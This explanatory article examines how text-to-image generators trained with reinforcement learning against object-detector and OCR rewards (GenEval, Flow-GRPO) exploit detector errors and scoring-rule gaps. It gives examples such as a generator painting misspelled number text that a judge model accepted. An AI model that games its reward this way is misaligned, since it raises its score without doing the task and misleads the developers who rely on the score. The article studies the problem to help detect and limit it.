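# Detector-based rewards for image generators: how detector errors are exploited, and whether ensembles and human audits catch it

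## How image generators are trained against detectors

A text-to-image model, or generator, turns a written prompt into a picture. It is first trained on a very large collection of captioned images. After this stage it can draw a convincing dog, but it can still put the dog in the wrong place, draw too many dogs, or misspell the word on a collar. Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes pictures, a program scores them, and training adjusts the generator to make more pictures like those that scored well. Some of these scoring programs use an object detector, a model that finds and names the things in an image. This reward takes little compute and looks objective, but detectors make mistakes, and training can push the generator towards pictures that score well only because the detector is wrong.

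### One training step

The prompt "a photo of a dog right of a tie" follows a template from *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark of 553 short prompts whose scoring code developers now widely reuse as a reward. In *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the generator makes 24 pictures for a prompt, each along its own random path from noise to image. These pictures can be rough because the method only needs their quality relative to one another, so *Flow-GRPO* uses 10 denoising steps for each instead of the 40 it uses for a finished picture.

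A detector then processes each picture. In one picture it marks a dog on the right and a tie on the left, as the prompt asked. In another it marks a dog but no tie, and in a third it marks both with their positions swapped. A fixed rule turns these detections into a score. The simplest rule gives 1 if everything the prompt asked for is present and in the right place, and 0 otherwise. The rule in *Flow-GRPO* also gives partial credit.

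If six of the 24 pictures score 1, the training program adjusts the generator's weights so that pictures like those six become a little more probable and pictures like the other 18 a little less. It then moves on to the next prompt. No person looks at any of the pictures, so the detector's wrong scores affect the update as much as its correct ones.

### What the tools return, and why developers like them

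For each object it finds, a detector returns a class label from a fixed list, a confidence value between 0 and 1, and either a box around the object or a mask of its exact shape. The GenEval benchmark uses the detector Mask2Former, which was trained on MS COCO, a collection of images labelled with 80 everyday classes. GenEval takes its object names from the same 80 classes.

A confidence threshold decides which detections count. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog and a tie, and the detector returns a dog at 0.96, a tie at 0.41 and a second tie at 0.12. At GenEval's usual threshold of 0.3, the picture is scored as containing one dog and one tie. At 0.5, neither tie counts and the same picture fails. At 0.1, both ties count. Ghosh and colleagues raise the threshold to 0.9 for counting prompts because the detector tended to return too many low-confidence boxes when several objects of one kind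 appeared together.

An OCR engine does a similar job for lettering. It reads the text in an image and returns a string, which the rule compares with the string in the prompt. If a sign should read OPEN and the engine returns OPFN, one character in four is wrong and the score drops accordingly. The string doesn't record whether the letters look good or whether the sign is in a plausible place.

The most obvious advantage of using detectors is speed. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes runs that reached 50,000 images in about four hours, too fast for any panel of human raters. Detectors also give the same image the same score every time, and their output shows why an image failed, such as a missing tie or a wrong count. Because reinforcement learning needs only a number from the reward, the scoring rule can include counts and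 if-then conditions that wouldn't work with methods that pass gradients back through the reward.

Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations on 1,200 images and found that GenEval's verdict agreed with annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. On images where all five annotators gave the same answer, GenEval agreed with them 91% of the time. The 1,200 images came from two generators of the time and a web-image collection. None came from a generator trained against GenEval, so these figures don't show how accurate GenEval is on images optimised to pass it.

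*BLIP3o-NEXT* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls GenEval and OCR scores "verifiable" rewards, a term familiar from language models, where a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rejects the comparison because a detector or OCR reward covers only a few attributes of an image and is an imperfect proxy for what people want. *GARDO*'s position is stronger, because a program can verify that the detector's output satisfies the rule, but the detector can be wrong about whether, for example, the picture shows a tie.

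### GRPO and the KL penalty

The usual training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which began as a way to train language models. Its central idea is to judge each picture against the others for the same prompt. If picture $i$ receives reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ pictures, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

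that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With six passes among 24 pictures, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each passing picture gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing one about −0.58. If only one picture passes, its advantage is about +4.8, so a rare success pulls hard on the generator, whether or not the success is genuine. If all 24 receive the same score, no picture stands out and the group gives the generator no direction. Black and colleagues had met the same obstacle with "a dolphin riding a bike", a prompt on which their starting model never succeeded. They judged that it improved only because training on other prompts carried over.

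To use these advantages, the training program needs the probability of each picture. A generator removes noise in steps, and if every step contains some randomness, the program can compute the probability of the path the generator took. Current flow-matching models normally follow a deterministic path from the initial noise. Liu and colleagues therefore add noise at each step, with a correction that in theory leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. The update then makes every step that led to a picture more probable if the picture's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. All the steps share one advantage because only the finished picture is scored.

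Many versions of the method subtract a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the generator moves away from its starting version. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The generator then maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the starting version}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues use 0.04 for their detector and OCR rewards. In their set-up, the divergence at each step reduces to the squared difference between what the two versions of the generator predict, times a known factor, so it costs little to compute.

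Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) explain in *DPOK* that without the penalty, a model may overfit to the reward and lose skill it had at the start. The penalty measures only distance from the starting version, so a correct picture of a new kind is penalized as much as an equally distant wrong one. An objection from He and colleagues is that the penalty holds the generator close to a starting version that was itself mediocre.

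### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is the score that training maximises in place of what people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the images get no better, or get worse, by the standard the reward stands for. He and colleagues give a formal version. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting generator, and $J(\pi, R)$ for the average reward that a generator $\pi$ earns under $R$. The proxy is hackable if

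$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde{R})$$

In words, some generator that is optimal for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the model did before training began.

The formal definition of reward hacking is hard to meet. Suppose that training raises a generator's true accuracy from 60% to 75% while its score rises to 95%. By the formal definition, this run shows no hacking, because the generator became more accurate. Yet 20 points of the score are false, and if accuracy stalled at 75% while the score kept rising, that last stretch is reward hacking in the ordinary sense. The definition also describes a generator after perfect optimisation, which real runs never reach. It relies on a true reward that nobody can compute, so people or other models have to estimate it.

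Three different things go by the name of reward hacking, and the dog and the tie can illustrate each of them.

A false acceptance occurs when a judge (any model or person that decides whether an image fits its prompt) passes an image that does not fit. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog to the right of a tie, and the generator draws a dog to the right of a long striped sock. The detector labels the sock a tie with confidence 0.6, and the image scores 1. If the generator produces striped socks more reliably than ties, training will exploit this false acceptance, and socks will become more common in its output.

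A false rejection occurs when the detector fails an image that matches the prompt. Suppose the prompt includes a tie, and the image shows a dog beside a chair, with a jacket over the back of the chair and a tie half hidden under the jacket's lapel. A person would accept the image, but the detector misses the tie and the score is 0. Training makes such images rarer, and over time the generator settles on ties laid flat in full view. Every image it still makes may be correct, so the loss of the others is hard to notice by looking through the output.

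Image quality can also fall in ways the reward doesn't measure. The detector and the rule can both correctly pass an image of a dog to the right of a tie, even if the dog's fur looks like plastic and the background is smeared. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on the score of a detector, Grounding DINO. The detector score rose steadily while automatic measures of human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. The damage depends on the measure, since the detector-trained model scored higher than the original for realism on a separate benchmark, WISE (0.410 against 0.355).

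Authors do not always mean all three when they discuss reward hacking. Liu and colleagues report very little of it, by which they mean that image quality and diversity held up. Their measurements cover lost quality but don't show how many of the passing pictures a person would also pass, or which correct pictures the generator stopped making.

In the examples of the sock and the jacket, the detector misread the image. A rule gap is instead a fault in the scoring rule itself, which a developer can identify by asking whether the verdict would still be wrong with a perfect detector. Suppose the rule passes any picture in which at least one dog is to the right of at least one tie. A picture with one tie, one dog to its right and four dogs to its left will pass even if the detector marks every animal correctly. A developer can close a rule gap by rewriting a few lines of code, but fixing a detector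 error takes a better detector or another judge.

### Where the practice came from

Two groups published reinforcement learning methods for text-to-image diffusion models in May 2023, and neither used a detector. Black and colleagues introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision and the score of the finished image as the reward. Their rewards were the image's file size, a predicted human rating of its appearance, and the similarity between the prompt and a description of the image by LLaVA, a model that takes in images and answers in text.

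In that work, the generator already exploited a false acceptance. When prompts named a number of animals, the generator began painting text that loosely resembled the number, such as "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles, and LLaVA accepted the text in place of the right count. The other method, DPOK, used ImageReward, a model of human preferences, as its reward and included a KL penalty.

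GenEval, a benchmark for image generators, appeared in October of the same year. In May 2025 Liu and colleagues used its scoring code as a training reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, and a parallel run with an OCR reward raised text accuracy from 59% to 92%. That same month, *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to images and video, with learned models as rewards and, by default, no KL penalty. Other teams have also rewarded detector output. Hong and colleagues list one project that used the detector UniDet and another, T2I-R1, that combined Grounding DINO with several other judges.

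The practice soon reached released models. Chen and colleagues trained versions of BLIP3o-NEXT, an open model from Salesforce, against GenEval and the OCR engine PaddleOCR, and they note that Qwen-Image's developers had also used Flow-GRPO. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) counted more than 200 papers in this line of work from mid-2025 to March 2026. Their count includes video, speech and 3D models and all types of reward, so only some of the papers involve detectors. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) describes the loop of sampling, scoring and updating as a general procedure.

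GenEval is now often used both to train image generators and to test them. Liu and colleagues removed duplicates of the test prompts from their training set, which guards against memorised prompts. But the 95% still came from the same detector and rules used in training, so any error the generator had learned to exploit would also count as a success in the test.

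## Turning a prompt into a score: objects, colours and positions

GenEval stores a short record with each prompt, and the scoring program uses this record instead of the sentence. For "a photo of a red bicycle", the record lists one object of the class bicycle, with count 1 and colour red. Each of these requirements is a clause, a single thing that the program can check. The program doesn't have to interpret the prompt, because Ghosh and colleagues built every prompt from one of six templates: a single object, two objects, two to four objects of one kind, an object in a given colour, two objects in two colours, and two objects in a stated position. They filled the templates at random, so the benchmark includes prompts such as "a photo of a hair drier below an elephant".

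### Finding the objects

The program first runs Mask2Former, then checks that the detections above the confidence threshold include each class in the record. For counting prompts, it also requires the exact number of objects. Other prompts have no upper limit, so an image with three books and two laptops passes for "a photo of a book and a laptop".

A picture counts as correct only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues' code also records a reason for each failure, such as a missing object or a wrong colour. The benchmark score is the average of six task scores, each of which is the fraction of that task's pictures that are correct.

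### Naming the colour

Mask2Former doesn't identify colours, so the program uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. For each object, the program crops the picture to the object's box and paints everything outside the mask grey. CLIP then compares the crop with a set of descriptions for each of ten colours, such as "a photo of a red bicycle" for red, and the closest match determines the object's colour.

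The crop and the mask matter most when a picture contains two coloured objects. Ghosh and colleagues measured CLIP's agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two-colour prompts, CLIP scored 0.01 when given the whole picture. Cropping alone raised this to 0.33, and cropping with masking to 0.49. Agreement between annotators was 0.65.

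Colour classification can still fail on objects with holes. Suppose the prompt is "a pink donut" and the generator draws one on a blue plate. If the mask covers the hole, the crop includes blue pixels and CLIP may classify the donut as blue. This is the tool's error, since a correct mask would prevent it. In training, it would favour donuts on pink or neutral plates.

The colour check also has gaps in its rules that a perfect mask wouldn't close. Grey isn't among the ten colours, partly because the program uses grey for the background and partly because Ghosh and colleagues found that grey objects tend to look close to black or white. CLIP must still choose one of the ten, so an ordinary grey elephant can pass as "a photo of a white elephant" if white is the nearest match. The program also gives each object exactly one colour, while the human annotators could tick several. A bus that is mostly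 red with a large white panel counts as red, though someone who asked for a red bus might not agree.

### Comparing positions

For position prompts, the program compares the centres of the two boxes. Earlier benchmarks did only this, so a difference of one pixel was enough to put one object to the right of another. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that people saw no offset when two objects overlapped or merged, and they added a buffer. If object $A$ has its centre at $x_A$ and width $w_A$, and object $B$ has its centre at $x_B$ and width $w_B$, then

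$$x_B > x_A + c\,(w_A + w_B) \;\Rightarrow\; B \text{ is right of } A$$

and the same formula with heights and vertical coordinates decides above and below. They set $c$ to 0.1, the value that agreed best with their annotators.

For a tie 60 pixels wide, centred at 200, and a dog 240 pixels wide, the buffer is only 0.1 × (60 + 240) = 30 pixels, so the dog counts as right of the tie once its centre passes 230. At 231, the dog's box runs from 111 to 351 and still covers the tie's full width, from 170 to 230. A dog in profile, facing left with the tie around its neck, can therefore pass "a photo of a dog right of a tie" without any detector error. The formula requires a distance between centres but doesn't limit how far the boxes overlap.

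A suitcase under a table shows the same weakness in the vertical direction, where it causes both wrong passes and wrong failures. The table's box includes its legs, so if the box runs from 200 to 600 pixels below the top of the picture, its centre is at 400, well below the tabletop. A small suitcase between the legs, with a box from 450 to 590, has its centre at 520. The centres are 120 pixels apart, more than the 54-pixel buffer, so the picture passes. A tall suitcase in the same place, with a box from 290 to 590, has its centre at 440. The difference is now only 40 pixels, less than the 70-pixel buffer, so the picture fails, although the suitcase is just as clearly under the table. A suitcase on the floor in front of the table passes easily, although it is not under the table.

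GenEval's prompts use the word "below", and Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to judge position on the flat image, from the viewer's perspective. By that standard, the suitcase in front of the table correctly passes. The pass becomes an error when a developer uses the rule to teach a generator what people mean by "under", because training would then favour small suitcases placed low in the picture, whether or not the table is above them in the scene.

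### The graded reward

The benchmark's verdict is binary. The reward that the Flow-GRPO developers released gives partial credit, by a formula that Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, set out in detail. If the prompt asks for $c$ objects of a class and the detector finds $\hat{c}$, the object clause earns

$$1 - \frac{|c - \hat{c}|}{c}$$

The credit for a colour clause is the fraction of requested objects that have the right colour. The credit for a relation clause is 1 if the arrangement is right and 0 otherwise. The reward is the mean of these credits. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, use the same rule but give credit for colour or position only if the object count is correct.

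The reward for "a photo of a dog right of a tie" has four levels. Zhang and Liu measured the share of pictures at each level across GenEval's 100 position prompts. The last two columns give these shares for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO training.

| Reward | What the detector finds | Credits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one dog to the right of one tie | 1, 1, 1 | 15.7% | 94.3% |
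| 0.75 | one dog and one tie, arranged differently | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| 1/3 | one dog with no tie, or with two ties | 1, 0, 0 | 38.3% | 3.6% |
| 0 or less | neither object, or one dog with three or more ties | 0, 0, 0 or 1, −1, 0 | 21.7% | 0.5% |

The second row contains four credits for a prompt with three clauses because, when the relation fails, the released code correctly records a 0 for it but then also records a 1. This makes the mean 3/4, while the formula as described would give 2/3.

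Partial credit makes pictures with the dog on the wrong side more probable during training, and the extra credit strengthens this effect. Consider a group of 24 pictures that roughly matches the shares before training: four score 1, six score 0.75, nine score 1/3 and five score 0. The mean reward is 0.48. After GRPO's normalisation, the four correct pictures get an advantage of about +1.5 each, and the six with the wrong arrangement get +0.78. Without the extra credit, those six would get +0.63. Under a binary reward, the four correct pictures would get +2.2 and the other twenty −0.45, regardless of where their dogs and ties were.

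Partial credit helps with prompts that the generator can't yet solve. Zhang and Liu generated 32 pictures for each of the 553 prompts and found 47 prompts on which the starting model never earned the full reward. A binary reward that required exact counts would give all of those pictures 0, so a group of them would provide no training signal. The graded reward differed between pictures on 45 of the 47 prompts. On position prompts, though, these differences reflect only whether both objects are present, because the arrangement gets either full credit or none.

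For "a dog right of a tie", one of the 47 prompts, the starting model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 pictures and the requested arrangement in none. In a group of 24 such pictures, 22 might score 0.75 and two 1/3. The 22 would get an advantage of +0.3 and the other two −3.3, so training would reinforce the dog wearing a tie.

After training, however, the generator got this prompt right in 29 of 32 pictures. Zhang and Liu's explanation is that other position prompts supplied some correct arrangements, and that what the generator learned from them carried over because all prompts share the same weights. They tested this explanation's predictions but didn't measure the weight updates directly. The credit for wrong arrangements didn't hold the generator at 0.75, since the share of pictures with that score fell from 24.3% to 1.6%. A correct picture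 always scored higher, and correct pictures occurred on enough of the training prompts.

The object formula can lower the score more for extra objects than for missing ones, which favours sparse scenes. When the prompt asks for one tie, two ties earn 0, the same as no tie, and five ties earn −3. A picture with one dog and five ties then scores −2/3, while a picture with no dog and no tie scores 0. The trained generator drew the objects spaced apart on a plain background, in nearly the same composition each time, but Zhang and Liu did not test whether the penalty on extra objects caused this.

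Developers can choose between graded and binary scores without writing new code, because the Flow-GRPO scoring server computes both. The documentation for yifan123's *reward-server* shows a test in which one picture gets a graded score of 0.75 but scores 0 under both binary rules. The picture belongs to a two-colour prompt, for which the formula gives 0.75 when both objects are correct but one colour is wrong, (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4. The code quirk does not affect this score.

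### Surplus objects and two standards of correctness

The graded reward reaches 1 only if the detector finds exactly the requested number of each object. GenEval's official rule requires at least that number, except on counting prompts. Zhang and Liu, who call the exact version the strict rule, applied both rules to the same pictures with the same detector.

| Prompts | Before, official | Before, strict | After, official | After, strict |
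|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Colours | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Two colours | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| All prompts | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

On two-object prompts, more than a quarter of the starting model's pictures passed only because the official rule ignores surplus objects. This is purely a rule gap, because the official and strict rules were applied to the same detections. Every picture that passed the strict rule also passed the official one, so surplus objects account for the whole difference. Across all prompts, the share of pictures that passed only for this reason was 13% before training and less than 3% after.

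The official rule also checks colour and position only on the most confident detections. Suppose the detector finds a red bus at confidence 0.98 and a blue one at 0.95 in a picture generated for "a photo of a red bus". The picture passes because the red bus ranks first. A generator trained on this rule would get no extra reward for removing the blue bus.

The strict rule closes this gap but creates a smaller problem, because it can fail pictures that people would accept. For the prompt "a dog and a tie", it fails a picture with a second dog asleep in the background, and for "a book and a laptop", it fails one with a bookshelf in the background. Training on the strict rule makes such pictures rarer. A reward that counts exactly but keeps a low threshold would also fail correct pictures whenever the detector marks one object twice.

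The choice of rule also affects how large the improvement looks. Training raised the strict score by 0.41 and the official score by 0.30. The published rise from 63% to 95% uses the official rule, although the generator was trained with the strict one. The benchmark understated what the generator had learned about the detector's counts, because removing surplus objects does not raise the official score. A developer who used the official rule for both training and testing would not see surplus objects in either score.

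Even the strict rule doesn't measure how well an object is drawn once the detector has accepted it. In *STAGE*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro with GenEval's rules and found that visibly different pictures often received identical scores. They link these ties to unstable training. As a remedy, they give the top-scoring pictures a bonus that is larger when the generator's uncertainty stays close to that of its starting version. The bonus separates pictures that would otherwise tie, but it depends on the generator's own probabilities and doesn't measure whether, for example, a bicycle's frame is drawn correctly.

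### The choice of detector

Mask2Former's fixed list of classes limits what GenEval can check. Ghosh and colleagues point out that GenEval can count the people in a picture but not the fingers on their hands. The server that scores pictures for Flow-GRPO also loads a Mask2Former trained on COCO, so the reward has the same limits as the benchmark.

A fixed list also sets the boundaries between categories. COCO, for example, has separate classes for bears and teddy bears. When Zhang and Liu gave the starting model the prompt "a purple bear", it drew a purple toy every time. The detector labelled the toys as teddy bears, so the pictures failed, but every sampled picture passed when scored against the teddy bear class. No real bear is purple, so a person might well accept a toy, and these failures come largely from how COCO divides its classes. The Flow-GRPO model trained with a KL penalty kept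 drawing toys. A version trained without the penalty drew an animal in all 32 pictures, so it had learned COCO's boundary between bears and teddy bears.

An open-vocabulary detector isn't limited to a fixed list of classes. Grounding DINO, the detector in T2I-R1 and in Hong and colleagues' experiment, takes a picture and a phrase and returns boxes around the regions that match the phrase. A developer can use it to look for a hair ribbon or a lighthouse, neither of which is a COCO class. Ghosh and colleagues expected open-vocabulary detectors to lift GenEval's limits on classes and artistic styles.

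An open-vocabulary detector can accept wrong objects that a fixed-class detector might reject. A fixed-class detector has to choose between "bear" and "teddy bear", and this competition between labels helps it reject a wrong object. If a program queries an open-vocabulary detector only for "bear", there is no rival label, and a toy will probably match well enough to be accepted. That would fix the false rejection of the purple toy but cause a false acceptance when the user wanted an animal. A developer can add rival phrases to the query, but has to guess in advance which confusions matter.

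Grounding DINO also returns boxes without masks, so the crops in GenEval's colour check would include the background. Leaving the background in lowered kappa from 0.49 to 0.33 on two-colour prompts. A developer who switches to Grounding DINO and keeps the rest of the pipeline would need a separate tool to produce masks.

Changing the detector doesn't help with prompts that the rule can't express. GenEval's position prompts contain only two objects and one relation. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on the GenEval reward and tested it on other benchmarks. The generator's score rose from 0.769 to 0.851 on short prompts about basic relations, but fell from 0.819 to 0.445 on long prompts that describe a flat layout. Tang and colleagues also show that the detector misjudges partly hidden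 objects, which may have contributed to the fall. Training only on short template prompts may also have weakened the generator's handling of long ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

Instead of box geometry, they used a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to score the pictures. To train it, they made pairs of pictures, one from a long prompt and one from an altered copy of it, for instance with left and right exchanged. People checked the pairs, and the model was trained to score the correct picture higher. On 365 test pairs it chose correctly 95.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for a much larger open model without this training. FLUX.1-dev trained on its scores reached 0.891 on the long layout prompts.

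A judge trained on examples can learn that a suitcase between the legs of a table is under it, wherever the centres of their bounding boxes lie. But the developer can no longer see why a picture scored badly. When GenEval rejects the tall suitcase, anyone can trace the rejection to a 70-pixel buffer and change the formula, whereas an error in a learned score appears only as a number that is too high or too low.

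## Occlusion and unusual styles: correct images the detector rejects

A detector that misses a tie half hidden under a jacket rejects a correct picture. Such false rejections are more common when one object hides part of another (occlusion) and when the picture is a drawing or a painting. Training makes the rejected kinds of pictures rarer, so the generator can lose whole layouts and styles.

### Partly hidden objects

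Wei, Wang and Bhalerao (2024), in *COCO-OLAC*, sorted 35,000 COCO photographs by hand into three levels of occlusion. A photograph is "low" if none of its labelled objects is hidden, "mid" if its most hidden object is up to half covered, and "high" if that object is more than half covered. They tested existing detectors on 5,000 of the photographs and measured average precision (AP). This score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Mask2Former's AP was 56.5 at low occlusion, 45.1 at mid and 35.8 at high. The AP of a related detector, Mask DINO, fell from 56.4 at low occlusion to 38.8 at high.

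Occlusion probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since photographs with a lot of overlap also tend to contain more and smaller objects. When Mask2Former only had to give each pixel a class, without separating objects, its score on the same test hardly changed (60.4, 61.2 and 58.1). It apparently still recognises part of a half-hidden car as car, but has trouble marking it as a separate object. The pixel score may hide some recognition failures, though, because small visible slivers count for little in it.

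One common explanation is that detectors are trained on too few occluded objects. *Deep Occlusion-Aware Instance Segmentation with Overlapping BiLayers* (2021) reports that most objects in COCO are not significantly occluded, but Wei and colleagues put 12,081 of their 30,000 training photographs in the high-occlusion group and only 6,668 in the low one. Both can be true, because a photograph with one mostly hidden car and ten clear ones counts as high-occlusion. Wei and colleagues also retrained Mask2Former with an extra objective based on their labels, but its AP at high occlusion barely changed, going from 24.8 to 24.7.

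Overlapping boxes cause further misses. Many older detectors propose several boxes for each object, then delete any box that overlaps too much with a more confident box of the same class. This can remove the only box around one of two dogs standing close together. Mask2Former and Grounding DINO predict a set of objects directly and don't depend on this step, but they can still put a single box around several objects.

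In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, Yuanzhi He (2026) found such merged boxes in simulated scenes for robots. Each scene contained a target, such as a soup can, and 3 to 12 other food items. The simulator supplied the exact count of visible target pixels, so the measure of occlusion didn't depend on any detector. Grounding DINO's most confident box tended to enclose the whole cluster, even when the target was in full view. A position rule that compares box centres would then use the cluster's centre instead of the target's.

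A confidence threshold can also turn a gradual loss of confidence into a miss. When the other items formed a wall in front of the target, the detector OWLv2's average confidence fell from 0.12 with 3 items to 0.04 with 12. Grounding DINO's stayed near 0.40 because it was marking similar items in the wall, even though the share of scenes with a visible target dropped from 100% to 12%. On real video, Grounding DINO's average confidence fell from 0.73 for fully visible objects to 0.53 for objects showing less than about a third of their usual area. It still reported the object in 99% of those frames, but 94% of its boxes missed the object. A reward built on Grounding DINO may therefore count a hidden object as present and then check its colour or position in the wrong place.

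Clutter lowered Grounding DINO's confidence even when it didn't hide the target. In another layout, the items formed a ring around the target, which stayed visible in all but one scene. Grounding DINO's confidence exceeded the threshold of 0.35 in every scene with 3 items in the ring, but in only about 40% of scenes with 12. Nearly all of the failures would have been false rejections if the detector had been used to reward pictures for containing the target. The target covered only about 209 pixels, roughly a 14-by-14 square, so clutter might affect the detection of larger objects less.

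### Drawings, paintings and odd angles

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of style with 6,782 images of the 80 COCO classes, collected from the internet. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, had an average precision (AP) of 37.4 on ordinary COCO photographs. On the COCO-O images, its AP was 25.1 for bad weather (rain, snow or fog), 23.3 for paintings, 16.3 for handmade objects such as origami and toys, 13.9 for cartoons, 10.1 for tattoos and 9.8 for sketches.

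The scores fall roughly as the images lose colour, texture and detail. A detector trained on photographs can use fur and shading to find a dog, but a line drawing has only an outline. Most detectors failed on images of characters from *The Powerpuff Girls*, which should count as people. Mao and colleagues also attribute some failures to changes of perspective. A cup seen from directly above, for example, is little more than a circle.

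The size of the drop depends heavily on the detector. The last row of this table comes from *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large vision model and a detector built on it. The other rows come from Mao and colleagues.

| Detector | AP on COCO | AP on COCO-O |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 37.4 | 16.4 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-S) | 48.5 | 25.5 |
| GLIP-L | 51.4 | 48.0 |
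| EVA | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 65.6 | 66.4 |

Mao and colleagues didn't test Mask2Former. Its nearest match in the table is probably Mask R-CNN with the Swin-S backbone, which lost almost half its score. The backbone is the part of the network that turns pixels into features. The detector built on DINOv3 shows no drop, but its backbone has seven billion parameters and would take far more compute to run on every training picture.

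Mao and colleagues caution that large models may have been trained on drawings and paintings, so their scores may not show that they can handle new styles. That matters little for a reward, which only has to work on the styles that users request. A developer who wants a more robust detector can gain the most by changing the backbone. Replacing it in Faster R-CNN raised AP on COCO-O by 8.5 points, while changes to the later parts of the network made little difference. Pathak et al. (2026), in *Robust Onion*, likewise attribute robustness to image noise mainly to the backbone.

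Open-vocabulary detectors can still fail on unusual styles. In the examples shown in *ExDet* (2026), one often missed objects in oil paintings, watercolours and cartoons. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a test in which AP fell to 19% after real objects on roads were replaced with generated ones. The replacements combined different concepts, so AP may have fallen more because the objects were strange than because a model had drawn them.

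These AP figures show which kinds of correct pictures the detector is likely to reject, but not how often the reward rejects them. AP also penalises boxes that fit loosely, and most GenEval clauses don't need a tight box. A developer has to measure the rejection rate directly.

### How false rejections change the generator

Suppose that when a generator is given the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop", half its pictures show the objects side by side and half show the book covering part of the laptop. Every picture is correct, but the detector passes 95% of the side-by-side pictures and only 60% of the overlapping ones. In a typical GRPO group, the mean reward is 0.775 and the standard deviation is about 0.42. The side-by-side pictures get an average advantage of +0.42 and the overlapping ones −0.42, even though most of the overlapping ones passed. Training therefore makes correct pictures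 with overlap less common.

In theory, this loss has a limit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, start from a standard result about the KL-penalised objective. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the starting generator produces picture $x$, and $r(x)$ is the picture's reward, then the best possible generator produces it with probability

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

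With a reward of 1 or 0 and a $\beta$ of 0.04, each passing picture gains a factor of $e^{25}$ over each failing one, so failing pictures almost disappear. Passing pictures keep their proportions, so the share of overlapping pictures would fall from 50% to 0.60/(0.95 + 0.60), or 39%, and stay there.

A real generator can't separate readable pictures from unreadable ones so precisely. Zhang and Liu point out that its output changes smoothly with the initial noise, so making one rewarded picture more probable also shifts the outputs from nearby starting points towards that picture. If the side-by-side layout passes the detector most reliably, many starting points that would have led to readable overlapping pictures can lead to side-by-side ones instead, and the share of overlapping pictures can fall well below 39%.

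Training can remove a style in a similar way, but only if the pictures for a single prompt differ in how easily the detector can recognise their contents. The generator learns nothing from a group of 24 watercolours if the detector fails them all. But if it passes those with hard edges and photographic shading and fails the looser ones, training moves the generator towards watercolours that look like photographs. GenEval's prompts all begin with "a photo of", so failing a sketch may be justified there, but it becomes a problem when a developer uses the same detector for prompts that ask for other styles.

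### What trained generators draw

For the prompt "a photo of a book above a laptop", training moved a generator away from a layout in which the detector often missed an object. In Zhang and Liu's tests, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the book lying on the laptop, often hiding it. Mask2Former found both objects in 12 of 32 pictures, and none of the 32 passed. After Flow-GRPO training, 31 of 32 passed, with the book and laptop drawn apart on a plain background.

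It is less clear whether the abandoned pictures were correct, and Zhang and Liu didn't collect human verdicts. Many people would say that a book lying on a laptop is above it, but GenEval's annotators judged position on the flat image and might have disagreed. The same uncertainty affects the reward levels that Zhang and Liu measured on all 100 position prompts. Some of the starting model's low-scoring pictures lacked an object or had one too many, while others may have contained an object that the detector missed because it was behind another.

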